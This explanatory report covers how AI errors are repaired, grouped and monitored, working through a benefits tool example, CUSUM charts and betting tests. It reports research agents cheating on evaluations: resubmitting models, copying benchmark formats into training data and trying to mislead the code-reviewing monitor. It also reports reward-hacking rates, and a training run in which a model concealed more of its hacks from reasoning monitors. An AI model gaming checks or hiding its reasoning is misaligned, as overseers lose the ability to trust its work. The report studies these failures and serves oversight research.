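Developers usually repair known faults themselves, but AI agents can now do much of this work for some kinds of fault. In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) had agents try to reduce ten failures in small open models of roughly 2 to 7 billion parameters. The failures included deception, claims that a source does not support, and sycophancy (here, agreeing with a user's mistaken belief).

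Five agents built on Claude Opus 4.8 worked on each failure in parallel. Each agent read earlier research, proposed a training method, and wrote it up before seeing any results. If a monitoring program approved the code, the agent trained the model for about 30 minutes, and a separate program scored the result. The agents then read one another's results and tried again, repeating this cycle for up to 48 hours.

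Each failure had three to five benchmarks (standard tests) that the agents tried to improve on, and one they never saw. The scoring program also tested general knowledge, mathematics and instruction-following, and rejected any method that significantly lowered performance in these areas. For all ten failures, the top method improved on the original model's score on the unseen benchmark. The selected methods also worked on models up to 4.7 times larger. But when agents optimised for only one benchmark, the improvement did not carry over to other tests.

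The agents also beat experienced researchers' best ideas on all seven failures for which the researchers had proposed any. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that the comparison was uneven. The researchers could not revise their ideas after seeing results, and the agents' score benefited from luck because it was the best of roughly 150 attempts.

In two comparison runs on sycophancy, agents with the full set-up closed 23% and 29% of the gap between the original model's score and a perfect one, so most of the gap remained. Chen and colleagues did not test whether the repairs would last through extensive further training on other tasks, which matters to any company that updates its models often.

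In a separate trial closer to commercial practice, an agent built on Claude Sonnet 5 tried more than 50 solutions on an early version of the more capable Claude Opus 4.8 in about 60 hours. Its best solution scored 65% on an automated audit of the ten failures, compared with 72% for the released model after Anthropic's full alignment training.

All this depends on a good measure of the failure. Before agents could work on the benefits tool's doubled wages, someone would have to notice the error and build a test for it. *Automated alignment is harder than you think* (2026) argues that when people cannot easily judge whether the work is right, agents' research could contain systematic errors that neither people nor other agents notice, leaving everyone wrongly confident in the result.

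Agents may also try to pass the test without repairing the fault. Chen and colleagues found cheating in 39 of 1,601 attempts. Most involved resubmitting the same model to try to get a higher score by chance, but some agents copied the format of a benchmark into their training data or tried to mislead the program that reviewed their plans. None of the methods Chen and colleagues reported came from these attempts.

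The security company Gray Swan tested how often AI agents engage in reward hacking, which means passing a check without doing the task. TechRadar's *A model that cheats on low-stakes tasks points to larger problems* reports rates of 0.8% for OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra, 4.1% for Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2, and 10% or more for several other companies' models. A provider that uses agents to repair its system therefore needs a test that the agents can't see or change.

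### When a correction breaks something else

A repair can lower a system's overall error rate and still introduce new errors. Suppose a repair cuts the benefits tool's error rate from 2% to 1%, so that it gets 100 claims wrong each week instead of 200. Those 100 might all be claims that the old version would have decided correctly. The office would see a clear improvement, but 100 people a week would lose money because of the repair. For this reason, *An Empirical Analysis of Backward Compatibility in Machine Learning Systems* criticises judging updates only by overall performance. It also warns that an improved model can cause errors in other software that relies on its outputs.

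Retraining is especially prone to this because a model stores what it has learned in shared parameters, and changing them for one kind of case can affect others. Guan, Bates and Zhou (2025) warn in *Keeping Medical AI Healthy* of "catastrophic forgetting", in which an update makes a model worse at things it had learned earlier, such as recognising a rare condition. Developers can reduce the risk by mixing old examples into the new training data or by leaving important parts of the model unchanged.

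A repair to an explicit rule is easier to inspect, but it can have side effects too. If the provider set the benefits tool to ignore the second of two wage entries in any month, people who changed jobs would get the right result. But the tool would undercount the income of people who hold two jobs at once and overpay them, and few of them would complain.

*Medical Heuristic Learning* (2026) addresses this problem in a system where a language model repeatedly rewrites a program of medical decision rules. A list of current errors does not show whether the latest change broke something that used to work, so the language model also receives information about what got worse. The system keeps every valid version and chooses among them at the end, without assuming that the newest is the best.

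### When a correction hides the error

A repair can also remove the sign that alerted people to an error. Suppose staff find the doubled wages because the tool prints a warning whenever a claimant's income seems to jump. If the provider retrains the tool to produce fewer warnings, staff will override fewer decisions and the error reports will stop, but the tool may still refuse the same people.

Google measured a similar effect in a language model during a small training run that was not part of any production model. The training put pressure on the model's written reasoning, the text in which it works through a problem before answering. Over the run, the model used terms related to reward hacking 61% less often, but features of its solutions that suggest hacking became 26% more common. The share of hacks that it carried out without mentioning them rose from 11.2% to 36.4%. These figures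 come from Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026), as quoted in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (Cheng, 2026).

Anyone judging the run by what the model wrote about shortcuts would have seen a large improvement. A monitor that relied on those mentions could have caught at most about 89% of the hacks at the start and 64% at the end. In a comparable run without this pressure on the reasoning, the model mentioned hacking at about the same rate throughout, which suggests the pressure caused the change.

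Google avoids training directly against its monitors so that the model's reasoning stays useful for detecting misbehaviour, according to a passage the blogger thezvi quotes in *Gemini 4 Argon*. The same caution makes sense for complaints, staff overrides and warnings. A provider can use these to find errors, but if it trains the tool to reduce their number, it can no longer use them to judge whether the errors have gone.

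### What proof of a fix requires

The provider should first run the repaired tool on every claim where the office knows the tool counted wages twice. If the tool still gets these claims wrong, the repair has failed and no further testing is necessary. If it gets them right, it may have learned only those claims. The provider should still keep them and rerun the tool on them after every update, because a later change or a rollback could bring the error back.

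Testing the tool on new claims shows whether the repair works beyond the claims the provider used to make it. The new claims have to come from people who changed jobs mid-month, and staff should work out the right answers from payslips without seeing the tool's decisions. Counting complaints or warnings would not be a reliable test, because the repair may have changed those without fixing the error.

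A few fresh claims are enough to show that the repair had an effect. The old version got nine in ten claims of this kind wrong, so it would almost never get ten in a row right. The office needs many more to show that the error has nearly disappeared. After 60 fresh claims without a mistake, it can be 95% confident only that the error rate for such claims is below about 5%. Lowering that limit to 1% takes about 300 claims without a mistake, or nearly eight weeks at 40 such claims a week. During that time, staff could decide the claims while the tool processed copies in the background. The office could get an answer sooner by testing the tool on older claims that the provider has never seen.

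To look for side effects, the office can run the old and new versions on the same week's 10,000 claims. Staff need to check only the claims the two versions decide differently, because the repair cannot have broken a decision it did not change. If the versions disagree on 150 claims and 36 of those involve a mid-month job change, any unintended effects will show up in the other 114. This comparison covers only the kinds of claim that arrived that week, so the provider should add rare ones.

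The provider should not choose the fresh cases or see them in advance. If it tries 20 repairs and keeps the one that scores best on a set of claims, part of that score is luck, so the office needs to check the repair on another set. Some of Waymo's software fixes for its robotaxis failed to stop the errors they were meant to remove, so even a well-resourced company's assurance that it has fixed a problem cannot replace these tests.

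## How is a recurring error recognised?

An office recognises a recurring error by grouping the system's known failures and checking whether one kind of case goes wrong more often than chance would explain. The result depends on which failures the office treats as the same, where the reports come from, and how many cases of that kind the system handled.

### When two failures count as the same one

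Two failures may have the same output, happen under the same conditions, or have the same cause. Suppose the benefits office finds seven wrong decisions in a month:

| Decisions | What the tool did | Claimant's situation | Cause |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | Refused: income too high | Changed jobs mid-month | Wages counted twice |
| 1 | Paid too little | Changed jobs mid-month | Wages counted twice |
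| 2 | Paid too little | Employer reissued a payslip | Wages counted twice |
| 1 | Refused: income too high | Self-employed | Expenses ignored |
| 1 | Refused: document missing | Changed jobs mid-month | Second payslip unreadable |

Grouping the failures by output makes the refusals for high income and the underpayments the largest groups, with three failures each. Grouping them by conditions puts together four failures that involve people who changed jobs. Grouping them by cause puts together five that come from doubled wages.

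Outputs are the easiest to compare but the least informative, because one fault can produce both refusals and underpayments. The cause matters most for the repair but is unknown at first. The office therefore has to start with conditions, which it can read from the claim and use to decide what kind of claim staff should take over in the meantime. Once the provider finds the cause, the two claims with reissued payslips join the group and the one with the unreadable payslip leaves it. A contract that required action after five repeats would have to specify whether to count them by output, condition or cause, or the provider could choose the lowest count.

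The office also has to decide how similar the conditions must be for an error to count as recurring. *When Errors Become Narratives* (Wu, 2026) studied 22 failures in a personal-assistant agent that ran about 40 scheduled jobs. Wu first sorted the failures by the job or file that had failed, but dropped this scheme because the same mechanism kept turning up in unrelated jobs. In one case, a programmer's tool left out a necessary line of code in eight scripts, two days after the same omission was fixed elsewhere. Sorting by mechanism counts these as one fault that occurred nine times rather than as nine separate faults.

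Public records of AI failures have the same problem. In October 2025 the AI Incident Database, a crowdsourced collection, held 5,300 reports but only 1,200 incidents, according to *AI Incident Monitoring through a Public Health Lens* (2026). *The Agent Incident Registry* (2026) gives a malware campaign one record, however many victims it had.

### From a report to a repair

FRACAS, the engineers' system for recording failures and correcting their causes, is decades old. The US Navy issued a standard for it in 1985, which the Reliability Analysis Center's *A Primer for DoD Reliability, Maintainability, Safety and Logistics Standards* (1992) summarises. ISO's *Space systems — Failure reporting, analysis and corrective action (FRACA) process requirements* (2025) covers a similar process for space systems, including their software. For the benefits tool, it could work like this:

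1. Record the failure. The report needs the claim, the decision, the right answer and the exact version of the tool. Wu would add how long the failure went unnoticed and who finally noticed it. Engineers then confirm that the failure is real, either by repeating it or by finding other evidence.
2. Classify it by type and severity. A refusal that leaves someone unable to pay rent comes before a misspelt letter. Large programmes can produce more reports than managers can read, so the Reliability Analysis Center suggests a monthly list of the ten most significant failures.
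3. Group it with earlier failures. This requires searchable records, including records of cases that engineers have already closed.
4. Find the cause, which may lie outside the model. *Why Does the LLM Stop Computing* (2026) examined 705 failures that users of open-source language models had reported, and traced the main reliability problems to configuration, deployment and the surrounding software. *AgentFixer* (2026) traced one failure to a data field called "applications" that should have been "available_apps".
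5. Correct the cause, or record the reason for not doing so. The correction should also cover similar equipment, so the provider would have to repair the tool at every office that uses it.
6. Compare the failure rate before and after. If the failure returns, reopen the case.

Finding one cause of an error may not be enough to stop it recurring. Wu found that nearly every failure had a trigger, a design flaw that spread the damage, and a missing check that let it go unnoticed. Every recurrence followed a repair that dealt only with the trigger. For the doubled wages, the trigger is a second wage entry, the flaw is a rule that adds up every entry, and the missing check is a comparison with tax records. Asking employers to send tidier payslips would not change the rule, so the next unusual payslip could cause the same error.

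The Navy standard allowed engineers to close a case once they had identified a sound correction and planned how to carry it out. A self-correction duty would need a stricter rule, because a plan does not show that the error has stopped.

The comparison in step 6 can mislead even when the office uses rates. Offices tend to investigate a type of claim after an unusually bad month, and the next month will usually look better whether or not anyone repaired anything. Errors also tend to cluster. In the California self-driving data, Waymo's disengagements per mile seemed to fall by about 2% a month. But the monthly counts varied more than a simple model of chance allows, and once Pan and colleagues accounted for this, they could not distinguish the trend from zero. The declines at Cruise and Pony AI remained distinguishable from zero after the same adjustment. The office should therefore compare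 several weeks on each side of a repair, and check whether the error rate for other claims also changed.

### Who notices the errors

No single source of reports is enough, because each misses errors that another would catch:

| Source | What it finds well | What it tends to miss |
|---|---|---|
| Random audits | Errors that nobody complains about | Very rare claims, and errors that the auditors make too |
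| Complaints and appeals | Errors that cost claimants money | Overpayments, and people who give up |
| Staff overrides | Decisions that look wrong | Plausible mistakes, and decisions that staff never see |
| Outside observers | Problems the office did not think to look for | Systems that outsiders cannot test |
| AI graders | Suspicious cases among thousands of decisions | Errors that the grader shares with the tool |

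Automated software tests cannot replace people who read the results. The agent in Wu's study had 4,286 such tests, yet people looking at its output caught about 70% of the failures. Wu included only failures that the automated checks had missed at first, so the figure doesn't show that tests are useless, but it does show that a system can pass all of them while its users receive nonsense. Wu eventually set aside half an hour a week to read the output, and continued to find more of these failures this way than the automated checks did.

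Wu also had a language model review the previous day's output. This grader found real problems, including a fabrication, but it also had a bug and once wrongly flagged a complete text as cut short. An AI grader could read all 10,000 of the office's weekly decisions and pick out suspicious ones for staff to check. The office should still use the random audit to estimate the error rate, and can use the 500 audited claims to measure how many errors the grader misses.

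Outside observers often struggle to get a report to the right place. *FLARE-AI* (Longpre, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 12 systems for reporting AI flaws or incidents. One OpenAI form has seven fields, while a form from the research organisation MITRE has 53. To repair a flaw, a developer needs to know the model's version and whether the person reporting it used the model through a website, another product or a programming interface. Most forms have a field only for the model's name or leave these other details to free text. Only three of the 12 systems allow anonymous reports.

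A flaw can also recur across several companies without any of them seeing a pattern. Stanford HAI's *A Framework to Report AI's Flaws* (2025) explains that systems with similar training data or designs may have the same flaws. Longpre and colleagues found little evidence that developers share reports with competitors. On a smaller scale, if five offices used the benefits tool and each found two cases of doubled wages, only someone who saw all five offices' reports would know there were ten cases.

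Longpre and colleagues built a form that has six required fields and can send one report to several developers, security agencies and incident databases. Stanford HAI describes a proposal for a Disclosure Coordination Center, which would publicly track known flaws and what developers do about them. Both would make repeated failures easier to see. But the form is voluntary, and Longpre and colleagues have not yet measured whether it increases reporting or speeds up repairs.

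Databases of public incidents are a poor guide to how common an error is. *Whose Risks Count?* (2026) points out that most of their information comes from the media, so they miss unreported incidents and over-represent large, English-speaking companies. They are more useful for learning what can go wrong. If a newspaper reports that another office's tool counted wages twice, the benefits office should check its own claims for the same error.

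### Why a count needs the number of uses

Suppose complaints about the benefits tool rise from 30 a month to 60. The tool may have become worse, or the office may have started using it in a second region or sent claimants a letter explaining how to complain. *A pragmatic classification framework for AI incident monitoring* (2026) warns that incident counts mix together how often use causes harm, how much people use the systems, and how readily they report problems.

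Outsiders often have to guess how much an AI system is used. For self-driving cars, *AI Incident Monitoring through a Public Health Lens* uses the miles that companies report to California. For deepfakes, it uses the number of people who have bookmarked the software on the code-sharing site GitHub, a much weaker measure. *Underwriting the Agent Economy* (2026) found that AI use was growing substantially faster than recorded incidents. That would fit a falling rate of incidents per use, but the analysis had only three annual data points and counted near misses together with harm.

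The benefits office knows exactly how many claims its tool decides, but it still has to choose which ones to count when it calculates an error rate. *When Compliance Data Masquerades as Evaluation* (2026) argues that choosing this denominator is part of defining the question. If the tool decides 100 of 10,000 claims wrongly, its overall error rate is 1%, but if those 100 are the only claims of their type, its error rate for that type is 100%.

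### A broken claim type behind an acceptable average

Suppose foster parents make 1% of the claims, or 100 a week, and the tool normally gets 1% of each type of claim wrong. After an update, it gets every foster parent's claim wrong. The other 9,900 claims still produce 99 errors, so the weekly total rises from 100 to 199. That is 1.99% of all claims, just inside the office's limit of 2%.

The overall error count in the random audit gives only a weak warning. Staff would expect about ten errors among the 500 claims instead of the usual five, but ten or more would turn up by chance in about 3% of ordinary weeks. The office would need to combine several weeks of audits to be confident that the overall error rate had risen.

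Sorting the same 500 claims by type makes the problem obvious. About five will come from foster parents, and all five will be wrong. If the tool still had a 1% error rate for these claims, the probability of this would be:

0.01 × 0.01 × 0.01 × 0.01 × 0.01 = 0.0000000001

That is one in ten billion. Even with only two such claims, the chance of both being wrong would be one in 10,000, and the audit would include at least two in about 96% of weeks.

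These figures assume that the office defined the claim types before looking at the errors. Staff who start with ten errors and look for a feature that several share will nearly always find one, though it may be irrelevant, such as the claimants having applied on the same weekday. They would then need to check the suspected pattern on new claims.

Testing every type in advance has a drawback too, because it produces many false alarms. Suppose the office has 200 claim types and tests each one every week at the 5% level, which means that a type with nothing wrong has a 5% chance of setting off an alarm. The office will get about ten false alarms a week. If each one takes a day to investigate, the investigations will occupy two people full time.

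The figure of ten assumes that staff check enough claims of each type for such a test. If the 500 audited claims were spread evenly over 200 types, staff would see only two or three of each, and a single error would set off an alarm. The office would get about five alarms in an ordinary week, one for nearly every error in the audit, and would learn little more from them than from a list of the errors.

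The office could demand stronger evidence, such as a result that chance would produce less than once in 4,000 tests. There would then be at most one false alarm every 20 weeks or so, and the alarm would still go off if an audit included only two claims from foster parents and the tool got both wrong. But the office would miss milder faults. If the tool got 20% of foster parents' claims wrong, a typical audit would contain one error among five such claims, which is far too little evidence to meet the stricter rule.

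A better approach is to treat an alarm at the 5% level as a reason for a second check, in which staff examine 20 more claims of that type. Ten alarms a week would add 200 claims to the audit, an increase of 40%. Staff would find two or more errors in under 2% of second checks on types with the normal 1% error rate, and in about 93% of those on types with a 20% error rate.

### Language models and agents

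A language model may not repeat a mistake when given the same input, as a program with fixed rules would, because it usually chooses its words partly at random. If it makes a certain mistake in 20% of runs, a single rerun will miss it four times out of five, and engineers need 14 runs for a 95% chance of seeing it again. One correct rerun is therefore no reason to dismiss a complaint. Agents are even harder to check, because the files and websites they use may have changed since the failure.

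Failures with the same cause may also have no words in common. In one of Wu's cases, error messages ended up in the material that a language model was supposed to summarise, and it confidently analysed a "platform crisis" at the AI company Hugging Face that never happened. In another, an old system alert remained in a chat history, and the model answered an unrelated question with invented instructions for changing the computer's settings. In both cases the system had given the model text that did not belong in its input, but a search for similar wording would not connect them.

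Researchers often group descriptions of what went wrong instead of the outputs. In *ErrorMap and ErrorAtlas*, Ashury-Tahan, Mai and colleagues (2026) had a language model identify the first major mistake in each wrong answer, using other models' correct answers for comparison where available. They sorted about 7,000 failures from 83 models into 17 categories. These categories are useful for comparing models, but an engineer couldn't work out what to repair from one as broad as "missing required element".

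Other methods produce narrower groups but leave some failures ungrouped. *ProbeLLM* (2026) groups failures by how the model went wrong rather than by the subject of the question, and sets aside those that fit no group. *GRACE* (2026) sorted about 30,000 descriptions of reasoning errors into 138 groups and left 14% unassigned. One group contained 10,700 errors and needed a second round of sorting.

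*ProbeAgent* (Huang, Ma and colleagues, 2026) uses a program to test directly whether an error recurs. Suppose an agent calculates a total but stops before saving the report. The program proposes an explanation for the error, then creates new tasks that also require a saved file but have different data, subjects or formats. It runs the same agent on these tasks, and a language model judges whether the error recurs. The explanation passes if the program has tried at least three new tasks and the error appears in two-thirds of them.

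Of the 94 explanations with enough new tasks, only 20 passed. Another 26 errors recurred less often, and 48 did not recur. A convincing explanation of one failure is therefore weak evidence of a pattern. But some of those 48 errors may be infrequent. With three tasks run three times each, an error that occurs in 10% of runs would be missed about 39% of the time.

The number of recurring errors depends heavily on the grouping rules. Huang and colleagues sorted 961 failures into 505 groups. When they dropped a rule that kept loosely related failures apart, they got 23 groups, one of which held 650 failures. Their full method seems closer to the truth, since its descriptions matched new failures more accurately. Two annotators accepted 90% of the descriptions it assigned to 30 failures, but they also accepted about one in six descriptions that belonged to other, similar errors.

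This affects how much work a self-correction duty would involve. *The Architecture of Errors* (2026) proposes, as an untested assumption, that a small number of recurring patterns accounts for most language-model failures. If so, a provider could remove most errors with a few repairs. The same failures would seem to support this view when sorted into the 23 broad groups, but to contradict it when sorted into the 505 narrow ones. A provider should therefore set its grouping rules before it counts errors. It can then check a group by repairing the fault behind one of its failures. If the repair removes only half of the other failures in the group, the group contained more than one error.

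## How can monitoring show that reliability has fallen?

The surest way to show that a tool has become less reliable is to keep checking a random sample of its outputs and combine the evidence across weeks. One bad week is weak evidence, and an ordinary statistical test repeated every week will eventually signal a decline even if there hasn't been one. Monitoring the inputs takes less work because nobody has to determine the right answers, but it can raise false alarms when the inputs change harmlessly and miss an increase in errors when the inputs stay the same.

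### Why inputs and errors need separate monitoring

Suppose the benefits office starts serving a second town, where claimants are younger and more often self-employed. A program that compares this month's claims with last year's will report a large change. But if the tool handles the new claims as well as the old ones, its error rate will stay at 1% and the office will have nothing to fix.

*Statistically Valid Post-Deployment Monitoring Should Be Standard for AI-Based Digital Health* (Dolin, Li and colleagues, 2025) calls this covariate shift, meaning that the inputs change but the right answer for any given input does not. A new income limit causes concept drift, in which the right answer for a given input changes. Label shift is a change in how common each right answer is. In a recession, for example, a larger share of applicants may qualify for support.

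A fault in the tool can raise the error rate without any of these changes. Guan and colleagues describe a test in which researchers gave GPT-4 the same radiology exam questions several months apart, and it chose a different answer 25.5% of the time. Randomness in its answers may explain part of this, but a monitor that compared the two sets of questions would have found no difference.

Input tests can also be too sensitive when there is a lot of data. If the share of claimants under 30 rises from 20% to 21.2% between two weeks of 10,000 claims each, a standard test at the 5% level will flag the change. The change may well be real, but it is probably too small to matter to the office.

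Dolin and colleagues would first test for changes in the data. If they found one, they would test whether the model's performance had fallen, and then look for the groups of patients affected. This order saves work, but it could miss a faulty update, because an update changes the tool but not the claims or their correct answers. The office would be safer testing the error rate every week, whether or not the inputs appear to have changed.

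The office also has to decide what to compare the error rate with. Dolin and colleagues describe one test that compares performance with its level before release, allowing for an acceptable drop, and another that compares it with a fixed minimum. If a tool's error rate tripled from 0.3% to 0.9%, it could fail the first test but still meet a fixed limit of 1%. The office might then leave the tool running and ask the provider what had changed.

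Many organisations monitor inputs because they can't measure errors directly. *Monitoring Machine Learning Systems* (Naveed, Barnett and colleagues, 2025), a review of 136 studies and articles from researchers and industry, explains that the right answers are often unavailable while a system is running, so engineers use drift as a stand-in for performance. The benefits office can measure errors directly because it has 500 checked claims a week. It could still use an input monitor to notice unfamiliar claims on the day they arrive and check more of them.

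### Why repeating an ordinary test fails

The simplest plan would be to test each week's 500 checked claims for an error rate above 1%. At the 5% level, each test has a 5% chance of a false alarm, meaning a signal that reliability has fallen when it has not. That risk is tolerable for a single test but adds up over a year. The chance of no false alarms in 52 weekly tests is 0.95⁵², or about 7%, so the office has about a 93% chance of at least one and should expect two or three. If its contract required suspension at every alarm, the office would repeatedly suspend a tool that was still reliable.

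Testing the running total instead of each week's figures doesn't solve the problem, because each test of the total is another chance of a false alarm.

The office could raise the weekly alarm threshold to 14 errors. At a true error rate of 1%, the chance of a false alarm over a year would then be about 3%. But if the error rate rose to 2%, only about 13% of weekly audits would find 14 or more errors, so the office would wait seven or eight weeks on average for an alarm.

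The strict test is slow because it uses only one week's data at a time. Five weeks in a row with 11 errors each would never trigger it, although the chance of 11 or more errors in all five weeks is less than one in a billion if the true error rate is 1%.

### The CUSUM chart

A cumulative sum chart, or CUSUM, keeps that evidence. The statistician E. S. Page introduced it in 1954, and Dolin and colleagues cite a study that used it to track changes in the inputs of medical AI. The benefits office can apply it directly to errors. It keeps one running number and updates it after each checked claim:

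- If the decision was wrong, add ln(0.02/0.01) = 0.693.
- If the decision was right, add ln(0.98/0.99) = −0.0102.
- If the sum falls below zero, reset it to zero.
- If the sum reaches 9.21, raise the alarm.

Here "ln" is the natural logarithm. Each score measures how strongly a result favours an error rate of 2% over one of 1%. A wrong decision is twice as likely at 2% as at 1%, while a right decision is only slightly less likely, so it takes about 68 right decisions to cancel what one wrong decision adds to the sum.

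At an error rate of 1%, the sum tends to fall and stays near zero. It tends to rise once the error rate passes about 1.44%, or roughly seven errors in 500 claims. Without the reset to zero, a good year would leave the sum so far below zero that the office might not notice a serious decline for months.

In this example, a faulty update arrives after the third week. For brevity, the office updates the sum once a week:

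| Week | Errors among 500 checked claims | Change in the sum | Sum at the end of the week |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5 | −1.56 | 0 |
| 2 | 9 | +1.25 | 1.25 |
| 3 | 4 | −2.26 | 0 |
| 4 | 11 | +2.66 | 2.66 |
| 5 | 9 | +1.25 | 3.91 |
| 6 | 12 | +3.36 | 7.28 |
| 7 | 8 | +0.55 | 7.83 |
| 8 | 11 | +2.66 | 10.49 (alarm) |

The nine errors in the second week were due to chance, and a better week afterwards removed their effect on the chart. No later week reached 14 errors, so the strict weekly test would never have raised an alarm.

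The alarm level of 9.21 is the natural logarithm of 10,000. A general theorem guarantees that this level gives an average of at least 10,000 checked outputs, or 20 weeks of audits, between false alarms. A false alarm could still come in the first month.

To estimate the detection delay, which is the time or number of checked outputs between a real fall in reliability and the alarm, the office can work out how fast the sum rises. At an error rate of 2%, the average rise per checked claim is:

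0.02 × 0.693 − 0.98 × 0.0102 = 0.0039

Dividing 9.21 by this figure gives about 2,350 checks, or 4.7 weeks. In that time the tool decides 47,000 claims and gets about 940 wrong, about 470 more than it would at a 1% error rate. This slightly overestimates the delay because the sum cannot fall below zero, which limits how much an early run of correct decisions can postpone the alarm.

The guarantee of 10,000 checks is also far below the true average before a false alarm, which is roughly four million checks with the office's figures, or more than 150 years. An office that could tolerate one false alarm a year could lower the alarm level to about 4.25. By the same estimate, it would then detect an error rate of 2% after about 1,090 checks, or just over two weeks. If it mistook the theorem's minimum for the true average, it would accept hundreds of extra errors to prevent false alarms it could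 tolerate.

The delay depends on the number of checks, so an office that audited 1,000 claims a week would detect the same decline in half the time. It also depends on how far reliability has fallen. At an alarm level of 9.21, a jump to a 5% error rate would usually set off the alarm within a week, while a rise to 1.5% would take about four months. Dolin and colleagues list gradual declines as an unsolved problem, especially in small groups of patients. Guan and colleagues describe a study of 1.83 million hospital discharge records from Maryland, in which models that predicted deaths in hospital stayed effective for more than a year after training but gradually got worse.

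All these figures are valid only if the auditors know the right answers. If they miss half of the tool's errors, a true error rate of 2% will look like 1% and the chart will stay near zero. If they need three weeks to obtain payslips, the alarm will come three weeks later. The figures also require errors to be independent of one another. When errors arrive in clusters, as in the self-driving data from California, the chart will raise more false alarms than calculated.

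### Tests based on betting

Newer sequential tests let an office look at the results as often as it likes without increasing the risk of a false alarm. Many of them work like a bet against the tool. Suppose the office starts with an imaginary dollar. Each time a checked decision is wrong, its money doubles, and each time a decision is right, it loses about 1%, leaving it with 0.98/0.99 of what it had. If the tool's true error rate is 1%, the game is fair, because the average result of one round is:

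0.01 × 2 + 0.99 × (0.98/0.99) = 1

A player who starts a fair game with one dollar and cannot go into debt has at most a one in 20 chance of ever reaching 20 dollars. The office can therefore raise an alarm at 20 dollars and keep the chance of a false alarm to at most 5% over the tool's whole life. The weekly test had a 93% chance of a false alarm in the first year. The office can also adjust the payouts to the errors it has seen so far, provided that it sets the terms of each bet before checking the next claim and keeps the game fair.

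The drawback is that the test is slow to detect a decline after a long reliable period. If the tool has a 2% error rate from its first day, the office reaches 20 dollars after about 765 checks, or a week and a half. But if the tool first runs for a year at 1%, the office loses almost all of its dollar and would then need about 43 weeks at 2% to reach 20 dollars.

CUSUM's sum is the logarithm of the money in this bet, except that the office tops the money up to one dollar whenever it falls below that. The top-ups keep the chart quick to react after a good year, but because of them CUSUM can only ensure a long average time between false alarms and can't limit the chance of ever having one. The simple bet therefore suits a trial of a new or newly repaired tool, and CUSUM suits a tool that the office expects to use for years.

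When an organisation runs many monitors at once, for example one for each of 200 claim types, Dolin and colleagues recommend related procedures that limit the expected share of alarms that are false. Some of these procedures measure evidence by the money from each bet. The office would still have to investigate some false alarms, but it could plan for the number.

Conformal martingales apply the same idea to claims whose right answers nobody knows. The method scores how unusual each new claim is compared with earlier ones. If the claims arrive in no particular order, a new claim is equally likely to rank anywhere from most ordinary to most unusual. The method places simulated bets against this pattern, and its winnings grow if unusual claims keep coming.

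Its guarantee depends on exchangeability, the assumption that every order of the claims is equally likely. Dolin and colleagues consider this assumption fragile in hospitals, where cases are related through time, place and treatment. The same problem arises in a benefits office, where claims for heating costs come mostly in winter and the method might raise an alarm every November. Dolin and colleagues also object that the alarm does not identify the kind of drift or the people affected, and often comes only after performance has fallen.

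Dolin and colleagues prefer to compare a sample from before release with a later one. The standard tests for this also assume that the order of cases doesn't matter, because they treat the cases within each sample as independent and drawn from the same population. Comparing January's claims with the previous January's would account for seasonal changes but not for related claims, such as those from a factory that has just closed.

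Bayesian change-point detection continually updates the probability that a change has occurred and estimates when. This could help the office trace a decline to a particular update. However, the method requires a starting estimate of how likely changes are, which Dolin and colleagues say is rarely available or reliable in medicine. It also does not show which cases the change affected.

### Monitoring with few or no correct answers

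An office that cannot check 500 claims a week could monitor the tool's outputs instead. Guan and colleagues suggest tracking how often a model gives each answer and how confident it is. Suppose the tool normally refuses 30% of claims. In a week with 10,000 claims, chance typically moves the number of refusals up or down by about 46. A jump from 3,000 to 3,400 would therefore be obvious as soon as the office saw the weekly figures, without anyone checking a claim.

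The doubled wages would be much harder to detect this way, because they cause only 36 wrong refusals a week, which is less than the normal variation. Output monitoring also misses errors that cancel out. If an update made the tool refuse 200 people who qualified and approve 200 who did not, the total number of refusals would stay the same.

The office could estimate the tool's accuracy from its stated confidence. If the tool gives an average probability of 98% that its decisions are right, the office might expect about 2% to be wrong. This works only while the stated probabilities match real outcomes, a property called calibration. Guan and colleagues describe a nine-year study of models that predict sudden kidney injury. The models continued to rank patients by risk about as well as before, but their stated probabilities drifted away from the real rates. An office that relied on stated confidence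 could therefore lose its estimate of accuracy as the tool became less reliable.

Organisations can also check a system against something they can observe sooner than the right answer. According to Dolin and colleagues, hospitals use billing codes, laboratory results, or readmission within 30 days in place of readmission within 90. The benefits office could use tax records in this way for income, but not for disability or housing. The relationship between the substitute and the right answer can change over time, so someone has to keep finding the right answer for a few cases.

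Another option is active labelling, in which a program selects for checking the cases whose right answers would be most informative, often those for which the model's predictions are least certain. Dolin and colleagues cite experiments by Li and others in which such a method improved the detection of differences between two samples when the number of checks was limited, while still controlling false alarms.

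The office could not simply enter such cases in its CUSUM chart, because uncertain claims probably have a higher error rate than the rest and would set off the alarm even if the tool's reliability had not changed. The tool may also report high confidence when it counts wages twice, in which case the program would never select those claims. The safest approach is to keep a small random audit to measure the error rate and use the selected cases to look for problems.

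### How much monitoring happens in practice

Evidence from medicine suggests that many organisations do little such monitoring. Dolin and colleagues describe hospital monitoring as mostly manual, occasional and reactive. They cite a review that found post-deployment surveillance plans for only 9% of AI health tools registered with the FDA.

The 9% comes from 692 public summaries of approved devices, 62 of which contained a prospective study for surveillance after release. Other manufacturers may monitor their devices without mentioning it in the summary, so the true share could be higher than 9%. A hospital usually cannot tell from the public record whether a device is monitored.

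According to *From Bench to Bedside*, the FDA said in its 2025 draft guidance that manufacturers should have a plan for monitoring performance after release. One reason it gave is that AI models are sensitive to changes in their input data.

Dolin and colleagues limit their proposals to predictive models and exclude language models. For language models, some of the best evidence comes from companies' own accounts of faults that their tests missed.

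### Faults that Anthropic's and OpenAI's tests missed

In August 2025, users began to complain that Anthropic's Claude models were giving worse answers. Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues* (2025) traces the complaints to three bugs in the systems that run the models.

The first bug, introduced on 5 August, sent some short requests to servers set up for very long ones. At first it affected about 0.8% of requests to the Claude Sonnet 4 model. A routine change on 29 August in how Anthropic spread traffic across its servers made the problem much worse, and in the worst hour, on 31 August, the bug affected 16% of the model's requests. About 30% of the people who used Claude Code, the company's programming agent, during this period had at least one message sent to the wrong kind of server. Some had many misrouted messages, because a conversation that reached a wrong server tended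 to stay there.

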